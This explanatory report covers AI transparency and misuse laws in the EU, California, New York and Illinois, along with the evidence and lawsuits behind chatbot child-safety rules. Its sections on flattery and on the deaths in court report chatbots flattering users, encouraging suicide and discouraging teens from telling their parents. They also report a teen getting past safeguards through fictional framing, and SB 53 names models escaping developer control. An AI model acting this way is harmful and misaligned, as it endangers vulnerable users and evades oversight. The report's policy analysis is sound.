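# Regulating AI for transparency and against misuse: what the rules require and how governments disagree

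## What are AI transparency and misuse rules, and whom do they bind?

AI transparency rules are laws that require companies to disclose information about the artificial intelligence they build or sell. One law might require a shop to tell customers that the agent in its chat window is a machine, and another might require a company to publish how it tested a new model for danger. Misuse rules aim to stop people from using AI to do harm, such as designing a weapon or cheating a pensioner out of her savings. Many legislatures have also begun to limit how chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language, may behave with children.

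Most of these rules are new, and most bind companies, not the people who use their products. In the United States, the states have written most of them. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes many AI bills in state legislatures and little action in Congress. The European Union has one main law, the AI Act, which applies in all its member countries.

### From developer to user

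A pupil in Sacramento opens a homework helper that her school pays for and asks what caused the First World War. The reply comes from a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The firm that sells the helper rents this model from another company. The helper sends the model the pupil's question along with its own standing instructions, such as to keep the answer simple and not to write the essay for her. The model returns a few paragraphs, which the helper may screen before the pupil reads them.

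The company that trained the model is the developer. The firm that turned it into a homework product is the deployer, and the pupil is the user. Some companies are both developer and deployer, such as OpenAI, which trains its own models and runs ChatGPT on them. When the developer and deployer are different companies, EU law can place duties on each, according to the law firm CMS's guide *General-purpose AI models*.

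A legislature can attach a duty at any point along this chain. At the training stage, *California SB 53* (2025), which covers the most capable models, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which few companies can do. A legislature can also require the developer to publish a report by the time the model is released, or it can regulate the product. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which can sustain a social relationship with a user, and binds whoever offers one to people in the state, regardless of who trained the underlying model. Other duties apply during the conversation, such as showing a notice on the screen, or after someone has been harmed.

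A few rules bind people who use AI, though private users are mostly not covered. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) prohibits people from using a disguised bot to trick Californians into a purchase or a vote. The AI Act exempts personal, non-professional use, so someone who makes a deepfake (a realistic fake image, recording or video) and posts it on social media for fun has no duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* makes clear that someone who regularly earns money that way does have duties.

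The laws' names for the parties they bind are easy to misread. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, uses "provider" for both the developer of a model and the firm that sells the homework helper under its own brand. The school is the "deployer" under the Act. "Operator" covers almost everyone in the European supply chain, but in SB 243 it means only whoever offers the chatbot.

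| Party in the example | Term in the EU AI Act | Term in California law |
|---|---|---|
| Company that trains the model (developer) | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Frontier developer, if the model passes the computing threshold |
| Firm that builds the homework helper (deployer) | Provider of an AI system | Operator, if the helper counts as a companion chatbot |
| School that adopts the helper (also a deployer) | Deployer | No separate term |
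| Pupil (user) | Exempt when use is personal | Any "person", if she uses a bot to deceive buyers or voters |

Whether a law covers a product can be just as unclear. A homework helper that remembers a pupil's worries from week to week might or might not be a companion under SB 243. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that such questions may depend on subjective readings, such as whether a customer's repeated visits amount to a "sustained" relationship. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists five states (Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) with broader laws, which start from any bot that simulates human conversation but also make exceptions for business and other narrow uses.

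### Six legal tools

Lawmakers have roughly six tools to use on this chain, and most statutes combine several.

A disclosure rule requires someone to give information to others. The AI Act, for example, requires chatbot makers to design their products so that people are told they are dealing with AI from the start of the first exchange, unless that is obvious. This requirement changes little else about the product.

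Limits on behaviour or design change the product. New York's law of October 2026 bars developers from designing chatbots that pretend to be human with children, encourage them to hurt themselves, or talk lewdly with them. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that these are among twelve categories of forbidden features.

Risk assessment rules require a company to look for dangers in its own product and write down what it finds, and an audit brings in an outsider to check. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the state's AI safety law and explain each deviation (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

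Incident reporting is a duty to tell the government quickly when something goes badly wrong, such as when a developer loses control of a model and someone dies as a result. Illinois and New York allow 72 hours, and California allows 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours.

Government power to block a release is rarer. The strongest example is the European Commission's *Article 93*, under which the Commission, the EU's executive, may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Withdrawal keeps a product from reaching the market, while recall takes back or disables one that customers already have. The EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has had its formal powers since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes them as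 a ladder that starts with demands for documents. Before making such demands, the office prefers to hold what it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm. Developers do not need a licence or other permission from the Commission before releasing a model.

Liability makes a company answer for harm after the fact. Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Companies can also be sued under laws that were not written for AI. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their ordinary consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. Lawmakers do not have to foresee the exact danger when they draft a liability law, but someone has to be harmed before a company can be held liable. The threat of a lawsuit may still make a company more careful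 beforehand.

The tools partly overlap. A company that breaks New York's chatbot law may have to pay damages, but Levy reports that the penalties can also include shutting down the chatbot, which for the company is much like a ban on release.

### Who receives the information

A disclosure can go to users, the public or a regulator, and SB 243 requires all three. The operator must tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might mistake it for one. It must also publish on its website details of its protocol for conversations about suicide. From July 2027, it must report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times it referred users to a crisis service, and the office will post the data.

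It matters which of these a law requires. An on-screen notice may help a lonely teenager keep some distance from the AI, but she can't learn from it whether the crisis protocol works. If the protocol is published, journalists and researchers can compare what the company promised with what the product does. A regulator can receive information that a company would never publish. Under SB 53, the largest developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Secrecy probably makes the reports franker, but outsiders have to trust the office to read them well and act on them.

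In Illinois, developers must publish the auditor's report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it, but they may black out parts of the report. The EU also requires developers to give documentation to companies that build products on their models. Those companies may otherwise know little about what they are selling.

### Misuse by people and harm by the system

A man who asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous pathogen so that he can release it is misusing the chatbot. A company can refuse his request, watch for suspicious accounts and close them. A chatbot that drifts, over weeks of conversation, into encouraging a depressed boy to hurt himself also does harm, but nobody intended it. The boy has done nothing that a company could sensibly police, so protecting him means changing how the chatbot responds.

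California's SB 53 addresses catastrophic forms of both dangers. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help in making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which is misuse in the ordinary sense. It also includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control, which may involve no ill-intentioned person. In both cases the law places the duty on the developer, while anyone who tries to poison people is subject to criminal law, as they would be without AI.

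EU law uses the word "misuse" more loosely. The AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a product's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. A pupil who confides in her homework helper as though it were a therapist might well be misusing it in this sense, even with no bad intent.

### What force each kind of rule has

A US state law binds companies that serve people in that state, wherever the companies have their offices. In practice it can reach further, because developers tend to sell the same model nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the similar statutes of California, New York and Illinois already amount to a de facto national standard. A law passed by Congress applies in every state and can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. An executive order is a written directive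 from the president. Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains that it can have the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. A later president can revoke it. An EU regulation is similar to a federal statute. It applies in full in every member country, whereas an EU directive sets a goal and leaves each country to write its own law to meet it, according to the European Union's *Types of legislation*. The AI Act is a regulation, and it also covers American companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU.

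The European Commission has issued non-binding guidelines on the Act's transparency duties and endorsed a code of practice on marking and labelling AI-made content. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission warns that companies that don't sign may face more requests for information. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary.

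### How the rules arrived

California was early to pass a bot-disclosure law, SB 1001, which Governor Jerry Brown signed in September 2018 and which took effect in July 2019. A person violates it only if they use a bot with intent to deceive in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law places no duty on the platforms that host bots.

In July 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made voluntary commitments on AI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the seven companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. The document set no penalty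 for breaking these promises.

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and phased in its duties. The transparency rules for chatbots and AI-made content began to apply on 2 August 2026, but makers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output.

California's legislature also passed a strong bill in 2024, SB 1047. It would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to switch off models under their control, and it would have let the attorney general hold them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, though smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous,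 and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed that there was a problem to solve, and wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

After the veto, Governor Newsom convened a working group on the most capable models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* recounts that the group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and that SB 53 was the legislature's attempt to write those recommendations into law. Newsom signed this milder bill exactly a year after vetoing the stricter one. The legislature explained in the text of SB 53 that it was going beyond voluntary commitments because, although the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Newsom signed SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, two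 weeks after SB 53.

State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots alone in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). By September, twelve states had companion-chatbot laws, nine of them due to take effect in 2027. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law of July 2026 followed California's approach to the largest developers. California went further on children with Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September. The law requires chatbot operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors, according to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026). New York already had a companion-chatbot law, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed a stricter one for children on 28 October. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the first parts of the Illinois law.

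## Why do advocates say chatbot behaviour needs a law now?

Parents whose children died after long conversations with chatbots are among the best-known advocates of chatbot laws. Megan Garcia of Florida and Matthew and Maria Raine of California testified before Congress in September 2025. Children's groups and attorneys general of both parties have made similar arguments.

Advocates base their case for acting now on five claims. Very large numbers of people use chatbots, and many of them are children. Companies build chatbots in ways that keep users talking. Some users have come to serious harm. The companies' own safeguards fail. New products also reach the public faster than legislatures respond to the damage.

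Some rules can be justified without all five. For a rule about how chatbots answer people who are thinking of suicide, it is probably enough to show that many such people write to chatbots and some get bad answers. Banning companion chatbots for children requires some reason to believe that the companionship itself harms them, which is much harder to show.

### How many people, and how young

Advocates start from the premise that chatbots are widely used, which hardly anyone disputes. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* cites a December 2025 study by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. Nearly a third of American teenagers in the study said they used chatbots daily, including 16% who did so several times a day or almost constantly.

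Teenagers also use chatbots designed for companionship. In spring 2025, the advocacy group Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion at least once and about half used one regularly. But the 72% includes teenagers who tried one only once, and the group campaigns for restrictions.

OpenAI says that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Both figures are compatible with a serious problem among a few teenagers. If one in fifty spent five hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent nine minutes, the average would still be just under 15 minutes. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework can also confide in it. The Raines' son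 Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and by November, according to his parents, he was telling it about his suicidal thoughts.

### Why chatbots flatter

Developers commonly train a model partly on people's ratings of its answers. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the model can learn to flatter without anyone asking it to. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after users noticed it praising almost anything they wrote. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

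Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford University found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In their experiments, more than 1,600 participants received either flattering or more neutral AI advice about personal conflicts. Those who received flattering advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace with the other person. They also rated the advice as better and were more inclined to seek it again. This is good evidence for the second premise, because the researchers assigned the advice at random. The participants' preference for flattery also suggests why a company might hesitate to fix the problem alone, since its customers could leave for a more agreeable rival. However, the experiments tested advice about personal conflicts, which are very different from suicide or delusion.

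The evidence on emotional dependence is weaker. In 2025 researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and for different kinds of conversation, over four weeks. The heaviest users tended to be lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. But participants decided how long to talk, so the lonely ones may have talked more because they were lonely. The study also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

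The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 claim much more than these studies can support. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states treat flattery and the imitation of human feeling as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. Internal documents are the natural place to look for a company's intent, and some of Meta's have become public. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to twelve companies about sexually inappropriate conversations between chatbots and children. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) cites internal Meta papers that authorised the company's assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. Legislators can restrict flattery without proving intent,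 because the restriction would make sense even if the flattery were an accident of training.

### The deaths that reached the courts

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he died by suicide in early 2024, after forming a deep attachment to chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk with invented characters. She sued the company that October. According to Duffy, she alleged that the company took no proper measures to stop her son from developing an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot, that he withdrew from his family as a result, and that the platform responded inadequately when he began writing about harming himself. Court documents describe a chatbot encouraging him to "come home" to it moments before his death.

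In January 2026 Garcia settled the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which now employs both founders. The settlement came before a verdict and left open whether the chatbot had caused the death. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not available at the time. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that, after the agreement, the federal court in Florida dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or, with good cause, reopen the case.

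Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT "validated, encouraged and assisted" their son, in the words of *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from Tech Justice Law, which litigates against technology companies. They filed his chat logs as evidence. They say ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him several times from confiding in his parents and helped him draft a note. They also say OpenAI's monitoring system flagged his messages repeatedly and the company did nothing.

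OpenAI called the death devastating and denied responsibility. It said Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, had looked for information elsewhere, including on a suicide forum, and had said that people he trusted ignored his cries for help. The company said he got around the safeguards by pretending to write about a fictional character. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and people he trusted more than 100 times.

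That last point can help either side. The safeguard worked in the sense that the messages appeared. But if the parents' account of the other replies is right, ChatGPT recommended help and undermined that advice in the same series of conversations. A law that only required chatbots to mention a crisis line might have changed very little for Adam Raine.

The chat logs make these cases stronger than most disputes about harmful media, where nobody can reconstruct exactly what a child saw. A court can read each reply and judge whether a careful company would have allowed it. But the logs can't show how the same boy would have fared without the chatbot, and a boy already in danger is more likely than others to spend nights asking a chatbot about death.

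More families have sued since. California's courts have gathered many of the cases into one proceeding in San Francisco, and Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* says they all allege that GPT-4o is a defective product. The coordination order of the Superior Court of California (2026) includes the Raine case. In July 2026 OpenAI faced about two dozen such suits, and the families' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more, according to Swift's (2026) *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. By December the coordinated group had grown to 33 cases.

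One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father, Charbel, says in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) that ChatGPT led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and that it romanticised death when he asked whether he should kill himself. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that Mathias, too, had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, and that his parents had never worried about it.

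### A small share of 1.2 billion

Dozens of lawsuits are few compared with 1.2 billion users, so advocates often cite OpenAI's own estimates. In October 2025, when it had about 800 million weekly users, the company published the share whose conversations contained signs of a crisis. The table applies the same shares to the current number of users.

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People a week, at 800 million users | People a week, at 1.2 billion users |
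|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |

The last column assumes the shares have stayed the same since 2025, which may well be wrong, because both the models and their users have changed. The rows may also overlap, so adding them up would be a mistake.

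OpenAI could find 1.8 million people a week telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's state of mind. Suppose 1% of its 1.2 billion users seriously considered suicide in a given week for reasons of their own. That would be 12 million people, and if 15% of them mentioned it to ChatGPT, OpenAI would find 1.8 million. The figure therefore doesn't show how many people ChatGPT makes suicidal.

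The count is unreliable for other reasons too. Software that wrongly flagged one untroubled user in a thousand would produce about 1.2 million false alarms. It would also miss the many people in danger who never say so. To learn whether ChatGPT causes distress, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and didn't use it, or follow users before and after a change of model. Either way, they would need to look at what happened in people's lives as well as what they typed.

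The figure is better evidence for a narrower claim, that the law should cover how chatbots respond to people in crisis. Each of those 1.8 million people gets a reply, and if one in a hundred got a seriously harmful one, that would be 18,000 people every week. Advocates can defend rules on these replies without first proving that chatbots cause crises, just as a hospital has to treat patients competently even though it did not make them ill.

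### How well the safeguards work

When the Raines sued in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew longer. This matters because users are likely to become attached during long conversations. That October, the company reported that an updated GPT-5 had behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. About one answer in eleven therefore still fell short of OpenAI's own standard. Multiplying that rate by 1.8 million would not give a sound estimate of failures in actual use, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty.

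Outside researchers have found similar unevenness. In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had ranked the questions by how risky a direct answer would be. None of the chatbots directly answered the most dangerous questions, but in the middle of the range, how often they answered directly did not meaningfully follow the clinicians' ranking. The study tested single questions rather than the long conversations where OpenAI had admitted trouble, and the companies have since replaced the models.

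Companies have also added protections. Character.AI said in late 2025 that it would stop letting under-18s hold back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots, a stricter measure than most legislatures had considered. OpenAI introduced parental controls and break reminders. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger safeguards, in August 2026. Optimists can fairly say that the products in the best-known lawsuits have since changed.

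Advocates reply that many of the changes came after a death and a lawsuit, and that a company can withdraw a voluntary safeguard as easily as it introduced it. The Raines allege that OpenAI did this before releasing GPT-4o, when it removed a protocol that automatically ended conversations about suicide. If the Habib family's account is accurate, ChatGPT was still failing a suicidal 15-year-old in the spring of 2026, months after OpenAI announced its improvements. That is one disputed case, and it does not show how common such failures have become.

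### Whether existing law is enough

Sceptics of new legislation can point out that states have already sued OpenAI under existing consumer protection laws. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit in their own state's courts. They coordinated the suits and use the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. All of the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans.

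The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving parents and other customers by telling them ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. They say the chatbot has encouraged suicide, fed delusions, and given dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. The states also accuse OpenAI of using children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to find out which users are children. They cite warnings from whistleblowers as evidence that the company knew of the dangers.

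OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and that anyone under 18 needs permission from a parent or guardian.

The states want court orders that would make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works, along with civil penalties and damages. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some demands would also restrict work on self-improving AI models until the models can be shown to align with human values. These demands are broad for a case under a consumer protection statute, and a judge may well be reluctant to rule on them.

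Other governments had already gone to court. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing the company of suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The Canadian province of British Columbia sued in September.

Attorneys general have recently got results this way. In 2023, 42 of them sued Meta over the harm its social networks did to children, and in August 2026 the company agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. But those cases took nearly three years, and the measures bound only Meta, though it quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, made a related point in answering the eight states, saying the company wanted policies that "apply to the entire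 AI industry — not just one company". Only legislators or regulators can readily make rules that cover the whole industry.

It is also unclear whether the families can rely on strict product liability, which makes a company pay for injuries caused by its defective product even if the company was not careless. OpenAI argues that the rule would not apply because ChatGPT is a service. The families answer that choices such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety are design defects, much like a badly placed fuel tank in a car. If OpenAI wins the argument, the families could still sue for negligence, but they would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Courts have at least been willing to hear such claims. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt a separate wrongful-death suit that combines strict liability, negligence and California's unfair competition law, according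 to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

A statute could settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service in one sentence, whereas Swift expects the litigation to last for years. But legislatures have been slow too. California enacted its companion chatbot law about a year and a half after Sewell Setzer's death. The complaint that lawmakers can't keep up was more convincing in 2024 than it is now that a dozen states have such laws, though it still applies to Congress and the other states.

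### Help that a hasty rule could cut off

Some people benefit from talking to a chatbot. In experiments, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. They followed users for a week at most, so the results can't rule out that a habit which comforts people at first isolates them over several months. Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These were self-reports, and people whom Replika had disappointed were less likely to be included in the survey. But the families' evidence also consists of individual cases, so it would be inconsistent to count only the bad outcomes.

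A company facing heavy penalties for a wrong answer can easily protect itself by having its chatbot refuse to discuss the subject. Vague rules make this more likely. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories in New York's new law leave it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The law forbids a companion chatbot from suggesting to a child that it has emotions. Presumably the chatbot may still say it is sorry to a girl whose father has just died, but a cautious lawyer might advise the company not to allow this.

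The advocates' own demands also raise difficulties. The Habib family faults ChatGPT for not ending the conversation or alerting the emergency services when Mathias asked about killing himself, and the Raines object that OpenAI stopped cutting such conversations off. Ending a conversation with a suicidal teenager would at least keep the chatbot from saying anything more that could harm him. He might then call a crisis line or turn to his parents, or he might conclude that nobody wants to listen. A legislature should have some idea which is more likely before it requires chatbots to end these conversations.

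## What do chatbot laws require?

Chatbot requirements in California and New York have grown quickly. California began in 2025 with SB 243, which requires on-screen notices and a plan for users in crisis. In September 2026 it added safety assessments, audits and time limits for children in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. New York's S9051B, signed in October, prohibits chatbots from doing a list of things with children. Neither state requires a chatbot to break off a conversation with a suicidal teenager. A 2026 California bill, AB 1988, would have required a pause at such moments, but the Future of Privacy Forum listed it as inactive by late August.

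In late August, the Future of Privacy Forum counted sixteen chatbot laws in fifteen states, five of them from 2025. California and New York have since added at least three, including a four-year California moratorium on chatbot toys for children under 16. The Forum also reported that by November, legislators in 37 states had introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills during the year. At least fourteen of those bills, about one in nine, are now law.

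| | SB 243 (California) | Adam's Law (California) | S9051B (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | Most duties July 2027; first audits by January 2029 | January 2027 |
| Covered chatbot | One capable of meeting a user's social needs | Same as SB 243 | Any generative AI that converses in ordinary language and gives ongoing, adaptive answers |
| Exempt | Bots used only for customer service, productivity and similar work; bots in video games that stick to the game; simple smart speakers | The same, plus chatbots that universities offer only for teaching and employers offer only to staff | Customer service, efficiency, research and technical tools that can't discuss anything else; internal business tools |
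| Enforcer | Injured users | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents | Attorney general |
| Penalty | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one; actual damages for families | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages and surrender of profits |

### SB 243: notices and a crisis plan

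SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. The text of the law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers a system that gives human-like answers and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025), a law firm's commentary, emphasizes this focus on capability, which means a general assistant (a chatbot that will discuss any subject) may well be covered even if its maker sells it as an office tool. Another firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, reads the law as aimed at simulated companionship rather than ordinary task-based chatbots. ZwillGen's reading seems closer to the wording, because the productivity exemption covers only a bot that people use for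 nothing else.

Other states have copied California's SB 243. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies have had heavy input into many state bills. Some of the bills that became law in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots.

The operator of a covered chatbot must tell users that the chatbot is not human if they might otherwise think it is. It may not let the chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing suicide or self-harm content and referring anyone who mentions either to a crisis service. It must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. If the operator knows that a user is under 18, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing them sexual images or urging them to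 have sex.

SB 243 does not stop a chatbot from telling children that it loves them. Children's groups had wanted a stronger law, and The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI* quotes James Steyer, head of Common Sense Media, calling the law "basically a Nothing Burger".

### Adam's Law: assessments, audits and time limits

The groups had backed a stronger bill in 2025, AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for children if harmful behaviour was foreseeable. Governor Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, which a California Legislature analysis reproduces, he objected that the state could not prepare young people for a world full of AI by stopping them from using it. He promised to work on a new bill the following year. Connecticut has since adopted much the same approach as AB 1064. According to Tobey and colleagues, its law forbids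 offering minors a companion bot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

California's new bill, SB 1119, passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. It lets children use chatbots, but by default limits them to one hour per session and two hours a day across all of an operator's chatbots, according to the enacted text published by the non-profit newsroom CalMatters (2026). Operators must also turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of past conversations by default. Only a parent can change these settings, through an account linked to the child's.

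The law also lists fourteen kinds of output that an operator must take reasonable measures to prevent. They include telling a child that the chatbot is conscious or can feel emotion, expressing romantic interest in her, discouraging her from taking breaks, encouraging her to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, praising her excessively, and helping her hide her use from her parents.

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the operator must assess in writing how it might harm children. The assessment covers physical, financial and severe psychological harm, invasion of privacy and unlawful discrimination. The operator must describe how it tested for these harms and, if it used only publicly available tests, justify running no others. This is sensible, since a company can tune a model to do well on a public test. The operator must then reduce the risks it found and publish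 a policy explaining its protections.

Independent auditors will check compliance every two years, and sooner if a major update raises the risk to children. The operator sends the attorney general a summary of each audit and posts a shorter one on its website. The attorney general can demand the full report for cause, but the public cannot see it. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which probably include most makers of specialist companion apps, need no audit until 2032.

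Lawmakers weakened the bill considerably before it passed. Earlier drafts, also published by CalMatters, included a general duty to ensure that chatbots posed no unreasonable risk to minors. They would also have let families win punitive damages and required auditors to send their reports directly to the attorney general. In April 2026, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from a business coalition, called the bill an important step but opposed it unless legislators amended it. CalMatters reported that even OpenAI supported the bill by the time Newsom signed it.

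An apparent gap in the drafting of Adam's Law could leave children in California with less protection for six months than they have now, unless another law fills it. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder, and gives no later date for the deletion. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January, but the new protections for children start on 1 July 2027.

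### New York's twelve forbidden features

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), the text of bill S9051B, forbids twelve categories of feature. Several involve content that hardly anyone defends, such as sexually explicit material and encouragement of suicide, eating disorders, drug abuse or secrecy. Others involve deceiving minors about the chatbot being a machine, or putting engagement ahead of its safety guardrails. The bill does not require assessments or audits, or set time limits.

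The remaining categories concern ordinary conversation. A chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is human, is alive or feels emotion. It may not imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the child, offer personal opinions, flatter the child or ask unprompted questions about the child's feelings. It may not use personal or health information the child shared more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. The attorney general can add other features to the list if they simulate companionship or deceive minors.

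California's list of forbidden outputs is longer than New York's, but an operator there complies if it takes reasonable measures to prevent them, even if the chatbot sometimes produces one. New York bans the features outright. Its ban also covers any flattery, while California's covers only flattery that is excessive for the context, so a chatbot that tells a boy his dull essay is wonderful may break New York's law.

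The definition of a covered chatbot is also much broader. A research tool is exempt only if it cannot discuss anything else, so a general assistant is almost certainly covered. The ban also protects any user whose age the company has not checked, including adults. A company that doesn't want to check ages must remove the features for everyone in the state.

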